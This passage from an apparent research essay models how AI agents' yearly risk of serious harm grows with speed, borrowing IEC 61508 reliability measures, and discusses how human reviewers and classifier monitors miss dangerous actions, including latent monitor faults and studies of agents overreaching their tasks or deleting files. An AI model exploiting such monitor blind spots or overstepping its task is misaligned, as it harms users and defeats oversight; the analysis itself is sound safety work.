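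A 65% fall in ten years means the rate halved about every six and a half years. Progress worldwide has since been slower. Transportation Today's *Airline accidents drop compared to 2024* gives one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights for 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million for 2021–2025. Developers can update an agent much faster than airlines can replace their aircraft, so agents' failure rates could fall faster than aviation's accident rate did. But aviation had an easier target, because its traffic grew slowly. US officials expected commercial flight hours to rise by 37% between 1999 and 2007.

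### When the speed keeps rising

Suppose an agent's speed doubles every six months, so that the number of actions per year quadruples each year. Let $H(t)$ be the expected number of serious harms per year at time $t$, which is the yearly number of actions at that moment multiplied by the current $p$. Over $T$ years,

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1-\exp\left(-\int_0^T H(t)\,dt\right)$$

At a constant human pace, the example agent would take 693 years to reach a 50% chance of serious harm. If its speed doubles every six months and $p$ stays the same, it reaches that point in about five years. If $p$ also halves once a year, it takes about nine years. The yearly chance stays at 0.1% only if $p$ halves every six months, which means $p$ has to be about 1,000 times lower after five years than at the start.

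Much slower growth also has a large effect over long periods. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models a civilisation in which each of many actors has a small chance every year of using a technology that destroys the civilisation. In one example, the civilisation has an even chance of lasting 600 years if the number of actors stays fixed, but about 190 years if the number grows by 1% a year.

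Holding the yearly risk steady does not keep the total risk low forever. Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, shows that with any constant yearly risk above zero, the chance of surviving $n$ years shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. Long-term survival is possible only if the yearly risks fall fast enough for their sum to be finite. If the expected number of harms starts at $H_1$ and each year's figure is $b$ times the last, the total is

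$$H_1 + bH_1 + b^2H_1 + \dots = \frac{H_1}{1-b}$$

Eubanks calls $1/(1-b)$ the "years at risk", meaning the number of years at the starting level that would add up to the same total. An agent at 100 times human pace has $H_1 = 0.1$. If the figure halves every year, the years at risk are two, the total is 0.2, and the chance of ever having a serious harm is 18%. While speed is quadrupling each year, halving the figure requires cutting $p$ to an eighth each year, or halving it every four months.

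Eventual failure can be certain even if the risk falls every year. If the expected number of failures is 0.1 in the first year, 0.1/2 in the second, 0.1/3 in the third and so on, the sum grows without limit. If it instead falls to 0.1/4 in the second year and 0.1/9 in the third, continuing in that pattern, the sum approaches about 0.16, which gives a 15% chance of ever failing. Adding a constant yearly risk from any other source, however small, makes eventual failure certain. Eubanks gives the example of someone who adds another backup disk every year, which protects the data until a disaster destroys all the disks at once.

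Few companies plan for an unlimited future, and one that will replace its agents in three years can add up the risk over those three years. The sum over an unlimited future matters for harms that would end everything people hope to do later, such as the loss of a civilisation.

### Decisive and recoverable harms

In *Low-stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so only average behaviour over a long period matters. Whether a situation is low-stakes depends on how much damage an AI system can do before people correct it by retraining. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler describes the opposite case, in which a very intelligent system could cause an irrecoverable catastrophe in a few actions.

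For an irrecoverable harm, the right measure is the chance that it happens at least once, because a second occurrence makes little difference. For a recoverable harm, such as a deleted file that staff can restore from a backup, it is the expected number of occurrences multiplied by the harm each one does. The example overseer misses on average one dangerous action a year at human pace and 1,000 at a thousandfold speedup. The chance of at least one miss rises only from 63% to practically 100%, so it barely reflects this increase. If each miss takes two hours to repair, the yearly repair time rises from two hours to 2,000, a full-time job.

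Speed can also move a harm from one group to the other. Suppose a company needs a day to notice and correct a failing agent. At human pace, the example agent takes about 274 actions in an average day. At a thousandfold speedup it takes 274,000, of which about 27 are dangerous and about three get past the overseer. Damage that was easy to undo when misses came a year apart may be much harder to undo when about three happen before the company reacts. Christiano adds that the low-stakes case can still be frightening, because if people cannot understand what an AI system is doing, a society can deteriorate through thousands of changes that are each too small to matter.

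### Risk per task and risk per year

The main objection to these calculations is that a faster agent also does more work. At $p = 10^{-8}$, completing 100 million actions carries a 63% chance of serious harm whether they take one year or 1,000. On this view, speed only makes the harm and the benefits arrive sooner.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes a similar argument about dangerous technology. If the future holds a fixed series of risky experiments, each with its own chance of catastrophe, running them sooner leaves the total chance unchanged. Speed can even reduce risk that builds up with time spent in some condition. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* distinguishes this kind of risk from risk that comes from moving to a new condition, and credits the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. For example, a company that gives an agent its passwords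 for the length of a project runs a risk of theft every hour, so finishing in a day instead of a year reduces the total risk.

The objection is correct when the amount of work is fixed. A company moving one database to a new server should choose the method with the lowest risk for the whole job. If a person would make more serious mistakes than the agent, the agent is the safer choice however fast it works.

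But when work becomes cheap and fast, people tend to find more of it to do. OpenAI's agents spent 440 working years on the Navier–Stokes problem in under four days, a job that probably no one would otherwise have given to people. When the amount of work grows with speed, yearly risk grows too, and the operator has to decide whether the extra output is worth it. Yearly risk is also the right measure for customers whose records the agent might leak, since they bear the risk but may not share in the output. It is also right for staff who can repair only so many incidents in a month, and for a company that one serious failure would destroy, along with all the work it had planned.

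The objection also assumes that $p$ does not depend on the date. Suppose monitors improve over time, so that $p$ halves every year. Doing all 100 million actions in the first year carries a 63% chance of serious harm. Spreading them evenly over ten years lowers the chance to 18%, because most of them happen under better oversight. Trammell and Aschenbrenner include an extreme case in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule and faster technological growth turns a finite total risk into an infinite one. They usually reach a conclusion more favourable to speed, because they expect richer societies to spend more on safety and faster progress to shorten the time spent in dangerous conditions. Whether their usual conclusion applies to a company's agents depends on whether faster agents also make its oversight improve faster.

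Aviation uses both accident rates and yearly totals. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million. A passenger deciding whether to fly needs the rate, while the number of rescue crews and investigators a country needs depends on the total. US officials set their 2007 goal for commercial aviation as a rate, but for private and other general aviation they chose a yearly total of 350 fatal accidents. Keeping accidents at a fixed yearly total requires the rate to fall whenever people fly more.

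### A Bayesian model of automation risk

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, developed a model close to the one above. Their formula gives the expected loss from a single decision:

$$\text{expected loss} = \text{chance of failure} \times \text{chance that a failure causes harm} \times \text{average severity of the harm}$$

The chance of failure corresponds to $f$. The chance that a failure causes harm covers both $q$ and $g$, and it depends on the level of automation, which runs from 0 to 1. Srivastava and Sah assume that a failed output always causes harm once it takes effect, which sets $g$ to 1. The model is Bayesian, so an organisation can start with an estimate of the chance of harm and revise it as incidents accumulate.

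Srivastava and Sah give the example of a lender that uses AI to decide 1,000 credit applications a month, with a failure in 3% of them. If 85% of failures go through without anyone stopping them, the lender has 25.5 harmful incidents a month. If human reviewers reduce that share to 15%, it has 4.5. Srivastava and Sah keep the number of applications constant, but if it grew to about 5.7 times as many, the lender would be back to 25.5 incidents a month even with reviewers stopping the same share of failures.

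The model assumes that the chance of failure does not depend on the level of automation. Srivastava and Sah think this plausible where one team builds and tests a system and another decides how to deploy it. They note that the assumption could be wrong if companies test highly automated systems more thoroughly, or if a larger volume of decisions exposes the system to more unusual cases. The second possibility matters most for fast agents, because it would make $p$ rise with $N$. If a thousandfold speedup also doubled the dangerous fraction, the example's yearly chance of serious harm would be 86% instead of 63%.

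Srivastava and Sah offer no empirical validation, and their one historical case is weak. In 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital 440 million dollars in 45 minutes. They divide that loss by an assumed maximum loss of 500 million and an automation level of 0.9, and conclude that the chance of failure was about 98%. But a single loss cannot show how likely it was beforehand, and the calculation treats the automation level as a probability. The case is better evidence for a limitation they acknowledge. High automation may have discouraged testing at Knight, in which case the chance of failure depended on the level of automation.

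### How reliable people are per decision

At a thousandfold speedup, the example needs a $p$ of one in 100 billion to hold the yearly chance at 0.1%. A $p$ that small is hard to picture. *Humans are very reliable agents* (alyssavance, 2022), a LessWrong forum post, roughly estimates how often people's decisions end in death.

| Activity | Assumptions | Deaths or fatal crashes per decision |
|---|---|---|
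| Driving in the US | One death per 100 million miles, 100 decisions a mile | 1 in 10 billion |
| Commercial flying | A handful of fatal crashes in 40 million flights, 100 chances to crash on each | About 1 in 1 billion |
| Cosmetic surgery | One death per 300,000 operations, 200 chances to kill in each | 1 in 60 million |
| Shooting in the US | 500 accidental deaths a year, 10 billion rounds | 1 in 20 million |

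The example's starting failure probability of one in 100 million is within this range. At a thousandfold speedup, the required failure probability is a tenth of the estimate for drivers.

Several readers objected to the method. One pointed out that a driver does not make 100 life-or-death decisions a mile, since the next decision can correct most bad ones. If only one decision in every ten miles could kill, the estimate for driving would be one in 10 million. The choice of unit does not affect the yearly risk, as long as $N$ uses the same unit, but it makes comparisons between a driver and an AI agent unreliable.

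Others replied that much of this reliability comes from engineers, who have spent a century designing roads and cars so that mistakes do less harm, and that surgery used to be far deadlier. People also tend to keep doing dangerous jobs only where they can do them safely. Another reader answered that the source of the reliability hardly matters if an AI system cannot use the same surroundings. Both points suggest that the estimates describe people together with their tools, rules and chances to recover. The estimates are comparable to $p$, the chance that an action ends in serious harm, but they provide little evidence about $q$, because an excellent driver can still miss one dangerous command in ten when reading an agent's log.

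The estimates also leave out deliberate harm. In the comments, the writer Gwern asked why gun accidents should count but not suicides and murders, and alyssavance answered that intentional killing is closer to an AI system having the wrong goals than to an error. For an operator's yearly risk, $p$ should include both errors and harm from wrong goals.

The post's main example of AI falling short, self-driving cars, is out of date. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven about 271 million miles with no human at the wheel. They had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The cars use only city roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). At one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance, too few for a precise comparison of death rates.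 Still, the record shows that an AI system can match or exceed people's reliability in a dangerous job when its makers restrict where it operates.

*AI demands unprecedented reliability*, another forum post, argues that people should hold AI to a stricter standard than any earlier technology because society will depend heavily on it. It claims that a technique that works in most situations "will surely fail" because AI systems will eventually meet every situation. Given unlimited time, any fixed chance of failure will lead to a failure, but this doesn't show how long that will take. At human pace, the example agent's expected wait is 1,000 years.

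In the comments on the post, one reader suggested the "five nines" standard, or 99.999%, that engineers often apply to computer servers. If this meant one serious failure in 100,000 actions, the agent working at human pace would have one a year, and the agent working a thousand times faster would have nearly three a day. Another reader recommended assuming that containment will sometimes fail and preparing a simple fallback, as nuclear engineers do when they shape the floor under a reactor to catch and divide molten fuel. Such a fallback lowers $g$, the share of misses that cause serious harm. An hourly backup that no agent has permission to alter would do the same for the company whose coding agent might delete colleagues' work.

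## Choosing between per-demand and per-hour reliability as speed rises

The yearly figures for the example agent multiply a fixed miss probability by a growing number of demands, which works if the overseer misses at random. If the overseer instead catches everything until something breaks it, the result can be far too high, or right on average but hide a rare cluster of harms. Engineers face this problem when they decide whether to rate a safety function per demand or per hour. An operator may face the same decision when the agent gets faster, even if nothing else changes.

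### When speed alone changes the mode

If only one in a million of the example agent's actions is dangerous, its overseer faces one demand in ten years at human pace, well below the low-demand limit of one a year. The agent reaches that limit at a speedup of 10. In general, the crossing comes at

$$s = \frac{1}{A f}$$

where $A$ is the number of actions per year at human pace and $f$ is the dangerous fraction. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, as in the running example, the formula gives 0.1, so that agent's overseer would be in high-demand mode even at a fifth of human pace.

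The same overseer program must meet different requirements in low-demand and high-demand mode. Lundteigen and colleagues report that under IEC 61511, the process industry's version of IEC 61508, a SIL 2 function has to keep working after one hardware fault in high-demand mode but doesn't have to in low-demand mode. Engineers can also overlook the change of mode. King's *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode* describes a tacit assumption in the process industry that every function is low-demand, but in each of five groups that King's colleagues reported on, between 1% and 10% of functions were high-demand.

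Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Chapter 7. Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, a set of lecture slides, question why the border between the two modes should be at one demand a year. A border that takes testing into account makes more sense. The first edition of IEC 61508 also required that demands on a low-demand function come no more than twice as often as proof tests, but the IEC has since dropped this condition. According to Functional Safety Insights (2016), an engineering blog, the standard's low-demand formulas rest on the stricter assumption that demands are at least ten times as far apart as tests. An agent that makes one demand in ten years just meets this condition if its operator tests the overseer yearly. At 10,000 demands a year, the operator would have to run a test about every five minutes. No crew could test a valve that often, though it might be possible with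 a software monitor.

Plant designers also have to assume a demand rate they cannot check before the plant starts. The functional safety consultancy exida warns in *The Unverifiable Demand Rate* that if the real rate is higher, harm can occur almost ten times as often as is tolerable, even though the safety function meets its design target. It recommends always assuming at least one demand every ten years. An agent's operator can raise the demand rate in an afternoon by starting more copies, so it would be prudent to design for the highest speed the operator will ever allow.

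### Chance misses and latent faults

Some misses happen by chance. A tired reviewer skims past a command they would have caught an hour earlier, or a monitor scores one wording of a leaked password just below its alarm threshold and another just above. At each demand, the overseer has an independent probability $q$ of missing the dangerous action. With $\delta$ demands a year, it lets through an average of $\delta q$ dangerous actions a year, and this number grows in proportion to speed.

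A latent fault lets through every dangerous action it affects until somebody finds and repairs it. For example, someone reorganises the company's mailboxes and the monitor's alerts start going to an address nobody reads, or a team gives its agents a new deletion tool that the monitor's rules do not cover.

Güdemann and Ortmeier make a similar distinction between failures per demand and failures per unit of time, and advise analysts to choose case by case. A sensor that runs all the time usually gets a failure rate per hour, while a mechanical device that has to activate gets a probability per demand. An AI overseer probably needs both, because it can have both chance misses and latent faults.

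A single measured $q$ does not distinguish a monitor that misses actions at random from one that breaks and stays broken. Suppose two monitors each miss 5% of dangerous actions over several decades. The first misses one in 20 at random. The second develops a fault about once in ten years and stays broken for half a year on average, until the yearly test finds it, so it is out of action 5% of the time. If an agent makes 10 demands a year, each monitor lets through one dangerous action every two years on average. As the agent speeds up, the number of dangerous actions each lets through can diverge widely, depending on how soon someone notices a fault.

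### How often a latent fault leads to harm

The derivation below covers faults that disable the overseer completely. Faults arise at a constant rate $\lambda$, demands arrive at random at rate $\delta$, and at intervals of $\tau$ the operator runs a proof test that finds any fault present. By definition, a dangerous action causes some harm if nothing stops it, so the first one to get through after a fault appears is the "first harm".

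If a fault appears at time $t$ after a test, there is a period of $\tau - t$ left before the next test. The chance that at least one demand arrives in that period is $1-e^{-\delta(\tau-t)}$. Multiplying this by the fault rate and adding up over the whole interval gives the expected number of first harms between two tests:

$$\lambda\int_0^{\tau}\left(1-e^{-\delta(\tau-t)}\right)dt=\lambda\left[\tau-\frac{1-e^{-\delta\tau}}{\delta}\right]$$

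Dividing by $\tau$ turns this into a frequency:

$$\text{frequency of first harm}=\lambda\left[1-\frac{1-e^{-\delta\tau}}{\delta\tau}\right]$$

The result holds when $\lambda\tau$ is small, so that two faults seldom arise between the same two tests.

When demands are rare compared with tests, $\delta\tau$ is far below 1 and the formula reduces to about $\lambda\delta\tau/2$, the demand rate multiplied by the average PFD, as in the ordinary low-demand calculation. When demands are frequent, the fraction in the brackets shrinks towards zero and the frequency approaches $\lambda$. Nearly every fault then leads to a first harm before the next test, so more demands can add few first harms. The two limits are equal at $\delta = 2/\tau$, which is where the first edition's second condition put the border.

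King uses a simpler version from a book by the safety engineer Trevor Kletz:

$$\lambda\left(1-e^{-\delta\tau/2}\right)$$

*Why 'Hazardous Event Rate' Matters*, a post on chipmaker Analog Devices' engineering blog, quotes the same expression from an IEC technical report. The expression treats every fault as if it appeared halfway between tests. It has the same limits, and between them its results are up to 15% higher.

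With one fault in ten years and yearly tests, $\lambda$ is 0.1 and $\tau$ is 1. Making the agent a thousand times faster, from 10 demands a year to 10,000, then raises the frequency of first harms only from 0.09 to 0.10 a year.

If the harm does not reveal the fault, the overseer stays broken for another six months on average. It lets through about 5 dangerous actions per fault at the lower demand rate and about 5,000 at the higher one. The table compares the possibilities, assuming one miss in 1,000 causes serious harm.

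| Type of miss | Let through per year at 10 demands a year | Let through per year at 10,000 demands a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chance misses, $q = 0.05$ | 0.5 | 500 |
| Latent fault, repaired after the first harm | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Latent fault, repaired after the first serious harm | 0.5 | 90 |
| Latent fault, repaired only after the yearly test | 0.5 | 500 |

Speed makes more than a slight difference unless someone notices the first harm and repairs the fault at once. That is plausible when an agent deletes a database that staff are using, but much less so when it leaks a credential. If staff notice only serious harms, the fast agent causes one about five weeks after the fault appears, unless the yearly test comes first. By then it has typically caused hundreds of less serious harms that nobody has noticed.

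At the higher demand rate, chance misses and latent faults, which last until the yearly test, both let through an average of 500 dangerous actions a year, but they distribute the harm differently across years. Chance misses spread it evenly, which gives a 39% chance of at least one serious harm each year. With latent faults, about nine years in ten pass without a fault, but when one occurs, it lets through about 5,000 dangerous actions, of which about five cause serious harm. The yearly chance of at least one serious harm is only about 9%, but the operator can learn almost nothing from a few clean years about whether the next will be clean.

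Many faults will be narrower than this and affect only some types of dangerous action. For these faults, $\delta$ should count only the demands that match the fault. If one demand in 1,000 matches, an agent working at human pace makes a matching demand once a century, and a fault of this kind leads to a first harm about once in 2,000 years. At a thousandfold speedup, the agent makes ten matching demands a year, and the interval between first harms falls to 11 years. Speed therefore raises the frequency of first harms most for narrow faults, because a slow agent would hardly ever encounter them. A monitor may have many narrow faults, and people who plan tests are less likely to think of them.

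Two of the formula's assumptions make it understate the risk from a fast agent. One is that repairs take no time. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Chapter 8. Calculation of PFH*, estimate that if demands come weekly, there is about a 14% chance of one arriving during a 24-hour repair. At 10,000 demands a year, about 27 would arrive in that time, so the operator would need to stop the agent while someone fixed the overseer.

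The formula also assumes that tests find every fault. Brissaud and Oliveira (2015), in *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand*, divide dangerous faults into those that automatic diagnostics detect immediately, those that a proof test detects and those that only a real demand reveals. Their calculations cover eight years and assume no real demand in that time. If a tenth of the faults in the example could be revealed only by a real demand, each would last four years on average instead of six months. They would add 0.04 to the average PFD, nearly as much as the 0.045 from the other nine-tenths.

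Incomplete tests can miss a large share of faults. In an example with oxygen sensors, *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests* (Brissaud, Barros and Bérenguer, 2010) estimates that a visual inspection with some electronic checks would detect only 42% of failures, leaving the rest for a yearly full test. There may be no full test for an AI overseer, in which case only real dangerous actions would expose some faults. A fast agent would expose those faults sooner than a slow one, but this helps only if someone notices the harm.

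### The same miss probability on two scales

The same overseer can rate near the top of one SIL table and fall short of the lowest level in the other. Suppose a monitor has a measured miss probability of $10^{-4}$, all of it from chance misses. In the low-demand table, this is the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4, the two strongest levels. If the agent makes 10,000 demands a year, the monitor lets through an average of one dangerous action a year, or about $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$ per hour. That is more than ten times the per-hour table's upper limit of $10^{-5}$ for SIL 1, the weakest level.

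| Speedup | Demands a year | Dangerous actions let through per hour | Level suggested by the PFD table | Level by the PFH table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | $1.1 \times 10^{-7}$ | SIL 3 | SIL 2 |
| 10 | 100 | $1.1 \times 10^{-6}$ | SIL 3 | SIL 1 |
| 100 | 1,000 | $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$ | SIL 3 | Below SIL 1 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$ | SIL 3 | Below SIL 1 |

Strictly, the PFD table does not apply to any of these rows, because IEC 61508 limits it to functions with at most one demand a year. It is easy to apply the table by mistake because testing the monitor gives $q$, which stays the same however fast the agent runs.

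At 10,000 demands a year, the monitor would need a miss probability below about $9 \times 10^{-6}$ to reach even SIL 1 on the per-hour scale. That is slightly lower than $10^{-5}$, the lowest per-demand target that the draft third edition of IEC 61508 allows for a single system. An operator who wanted this level would probably have to add overseers, make the agent less prone to dangerous actions or slow it down.

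The same problem arises in machinery, where a guard can face a demand every hour. Analog Devices calculates that at that rate, a guard with a SIL 1 probability of failure per demand would allow a hazardous event, such as a machine crushing someone's hand, roughly once a shift. A SIL 2 guard would allow one about once every two weeks.

A per-hour figure can also make an overseer look better than it is. Suppose a monitor never misses a dangerous action by chance but develops a latent fault once in 100 years. Its failure frequency is about $1.1 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour, which is within SIL 1 however fast the agent acts. If a yearly test is the only way to find these faults and the agent makes 10,000 demands a year, an average of 50 dangerous actions a year will get past the monitor. That is 5,000 times the quoted frequency, because the quoted figure counts each fault once, however many actions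 it lets through.

### The dispute over PFD and PFH

Many engineers object to using probability of failure on demand (PFD) when demands are frequent because they think it is too strict. King describes a safety function that fails once in 25 years, or 0.04 times a year, and is tested yearly, which gives it a PFD of 0.02. With one demand every ten years, multiplying the demand rate by the PFD correctly gives one hazardous event in 500 years. With 100 demands a year, the same multiplication gives two hazardous events a year. King rejects that answer because hazardous events cannot happen more often than the function fails.

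The error can cost money. King worked on a vessel at an oil and gas plant that collects gas on its way to a flare. A safety function protected the vessel from excess pressure and faced about 22 demands a year. Because of two mechanical relief devices and one other factor, only one in 50,000 failures of the function would end in an explosion. Limiting explosions to one in a million years therefore allowed the function to fail up to 0.05 times a year, or $5.7 \times 10^{-6}$ times an hour, which is SIL 1. Calculating with PFD instead gave a limit of 0.0023 per demand, which is SIL 2. King concluded that SIL 2 would have made the function more expensive to design, install and maintain for no benefit. Jahanian also prefers PFH for frequent demands because PFD can lead to over-engineering, but concedes that PFH does not directly reflect the reliability of a function that only responds to demands.

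King's argument depends on someone noticing the first failure. At the flare vessel someone probably would, since a burst disc would be hard to overlook. But if a plant ran on with a broken function until the yearly test, each fault would leave about 50 demands unprotected. At 0.04 faults a year, that makes two events a year, the figure King rejects as impossible. An AI overseer whose misses go unnoticed is in the same position, so the stricter PFD requirement is right for it. The stricter requirement is also right for chance misses, where the number of failures is limited only by the number of demands.

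IEC 61511 permits either measure for high-demand functions but, as Lundteigen and colleagues point out, gives no guidance on how to choose. The choice affects testing, because an engineer can work out a test interval from a PFD target but can't do so from a PFH target when there is only a single safeguard. In their example, which is also a flare system, the PFD target requires 1.8 tests for every demand, and making the limit on hazardous events ten times lower raises this to 18. At 20 demands a year, the stricter limit would require about 360 tests a year, which they consider unrealistic and likely to wear out the equipment. For an agent that makes 10,000 demands a year, even 1.8 tests per demand would mean a test every half hour. Lundteigen and colleagues suggest counting successful responses to real demands as tests.

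Eisinger, Oliveira and colleagues (2015), in *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode*, say this idea applies only if someone records each demand, checks the components afterwards and records the results. They simulated a safety function with two channels, either of which could do the job alone, at intermediate demand rates. At these rates, the standard per-demand (PFD) formula greatly overstated the risk, while the standard per-hour (PFH) formula could understate it.

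When tests were far apart, more frequent demands made hazardous events rarer over a certain range of demand rates, because demands exposed one broken channel before the other failed. At still higher demand rates, the frequency of hazardous events levelled off if the plant went offline for repair whenever both channels had failed, but went on rising if the plant kept running. An operator with two monitors could get some of the benefit of frequent demands by recording each monitor's verdict on every action. If the operator records only that the action was blocked, a broken monitor can go unnoticed for as long as the other one works.

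Other researchers would prefer one measure for all demand rates. *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems* (Hokstad, 2014) calls the standard's distinction between low and high demand "somewhat arbitrary". It derives a version of PFD that accounts for the demand rate and assumes that demands also work as tests. Engineers could use this version, or the resulting frequency of hazardous events, for both low and high demand, and keep PFH mainly for continuous mode. *An Exact Formula for the Hazardous Event Frequency* (Zimmermann and Hildebrandt, 2024) gives a single formula for low, medium and high demand.

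The frequency of harmful events is probably the best choice for AI oversight too, because it allows an operator to add up chance misses and latent faults:

$$\text{dangerous actions let through per year}=\delta q_c+\sum_j \lambda_j m_j$$

Here $q_c$ is the probability of a chance miss, $\lambda_j$ is the yearly rate of faults of type $j$, and $m_j$ is the average number of dangerous actions that get through before someone repairs such a fault. If a monitor has $q_c = 10^{-4}$ and the agent makes 10,000 demands a year, chance misses let through an average of one dangerous action a year. One complete fault every ten years adds an average of 500 a year if it stays hidden until the yearly test. Reducing $q_c$ further would prevent at most one miss a year on average, so the operator would gain far more by finding faults sooner.

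Engineers who choose PFH have to decide what it means. It once stood for "probability of dangerous failure per hour". According to IEC's *average frequency of a dangerous failure per hour*, a dictionary entry based on a 2021 machinery standard, "average frequency" has replaced "probability", but the abbreviation is still PFH.

The new name does not resolve an older ambiguity. Brissaud and Lanternier (2009), in *Les probabilités de défaillance comme indicateurs de performance des barrières techniques*, found that IEC 61508 sometimes treated PFH as a failure frequency and sometimes as a failure rate. A failure rate covers only the hours when the function still works. A failure frequency is an average over all hours, including those when the function is already broken and cannot fail again, so an operator can improve it by testing less often. Brissaud and Lanternier call this nonsense.

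For example, the monitor that develops one fault in ten years has a failure frequency, averaged over the test interval, of $1.09 \times 10^{-5}$ per hour if it is tested yearly, which is just too high for SIL 1. If it is tested only every ten years, the average falls to $7.2 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour and the monitor qualifies. Brissaud and Lanternier propose defining PFH as the probability that a working function will fail within the next hour. By that definition, the monitor has a PFH of $1.14 \times 10^{-5}$ with either test interval and does not reach SIL 1.

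Rausand and Lundteigen explain that "dangerous" can also be read in two ways, covering either every failure that disables the safety function or only those that lead to a hazardous event. For instance, the operator's software may detect a monitor crash at once. If the software then stops the agent, the crash counts towards PFH only on the broader reading. If the agent keeps running at a thousand times human pace, its next dangerous action will come within an hour on average.

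## Measuring how many dangerous actions overseers catch

The example overseer's miss probability of 0.1 is an assumption. To measure the real value, an organisation has to present an overseer with $n$ actions that it already knows to be dangerous and count the number $x$ that get through. The estimate is

$$\hat{q} = \frac{x}{n}$$

The overseer's own log cannot supply these actions, because a miss looks the same there as any other approval. The organisation can plant dangerous actions, as in a proof test, or have someone else search the record for real ones. Either way, the mix should match what the agent is likely to attempt. If a share $w_j$ of its dangerous actions is of type $j$, and the overseer misses a fraction $q_j$ of that type, then

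$$q = \sum_j w_j q_j$$

Overseers can catch some types of dangerous action far more often than others. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who reviewed every action approved 40% of this overreach. They approved 88% of the assistant's calls to an airport but only 21% of its public posts about the trip. Some of them probably wanted the call, so not every approval was a mistake.

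### One dangerous command in a coding session

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the largest measurement of human reviewers. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode.

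| Overseer | Dangerous commands caught | Miss probability | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers, all sessions | 143 of 1,053 (13.6%) | 0.86 | 0.84 to 0.88 |
| Testers, early in a session | About 17% | 0.83 | |
| Testers, after 50 or more prompts | About 5% | 0.95 | |
| Auto mode | 937 of 1,053 (89%) | 0.11 | 0.09 to 0.13 |

The classifier's catch rate didn't change with session length, and it missed only six of the commands that testers caught. The example's value of 0.1 is close to the classifier's result but far from the testers'. A reviewer who misses 86% of dangerous actions reduces the risk by a factor of only about 1.2.

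The testers worked in an environment that Anthropic had set up for the study, so they had no code or data of their own to lose and might have read less carefully than someone whose own database was at risk. But they knew they were being evaluated, and the command was plainly dangerous. Everyday users often have neither advantage. The study cannot show which of these opposing biases is stronger.

Anthropic was also assessing its own product, in the announcement that made it the default. Anthropic does not report how many different commands the testers saw. If there were only a few dozen, the classifier's result is based on far fewer than 1,053 independent cases, and its interval should be wider.

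Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the result would look the same whether every tester had a 14% chance of catching it or one tester in seven would catch nearly every dangerous command and the rest would catch none. A company with a single reviewer needs to know which is true. The decline during sessions could also reflect differences between testers, because those who had already seen 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

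Weaker evidence from ordinary use supports the same conclusion. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. In auto mode, 2.4% did. But users choose their own mode, and some may approve manually because their work is riskier.

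### Single prompts and whole plans

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts and reject the other 3%. The approval rate doesn't measure $q$, because most prompts are for safe commands and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. But late in a session the testers caught 5% of dangerous actions, close to the 3% they would have caught on average by rejecting 3% of prompts at random.

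The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts a task. This rate isn't a measure of safety either, since a user may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, but it does suggest that people read plans. A user mainly has to know what they want to judge a plan, whereas judging a command requires working out what it will do, often with little information. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the same standard clean-up command deletes temporary build files in one project and the source code in another, because the file it calls on is different.

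*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often problems with user review contribute when agents damage files. It covers 290 reports of such damage and names user review as a factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt told the user too little (some reports involve both). According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), users described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure. Developers call this approval fatigue, and it means a long record of approvals may reflect habit more than trust.

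Better prompts help overseers catch unsafe requests. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers make 12 decisions each, half of them on unsafe requests. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asks to send a file with a harmless name that contains the raw invoices.

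| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

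Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information, which also took them longer to read. The benefit of rearranging the facts is uncertain, because the 95% interval for that difference includes zero. Even with the best prompt, $q$ was 0.24, and the volunteers had good reason to be suspicious because half the requests were unsafe. In the running example, if a tenth of the agent's actions need approval and these include every dangerous one, only one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. Reviewers would probably miss a larger share of dangerous actions when they are that rare.

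### The classifier's two stages

By 12 November 2026, interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), so for many users the classifier has replaced the person as the first overseer.

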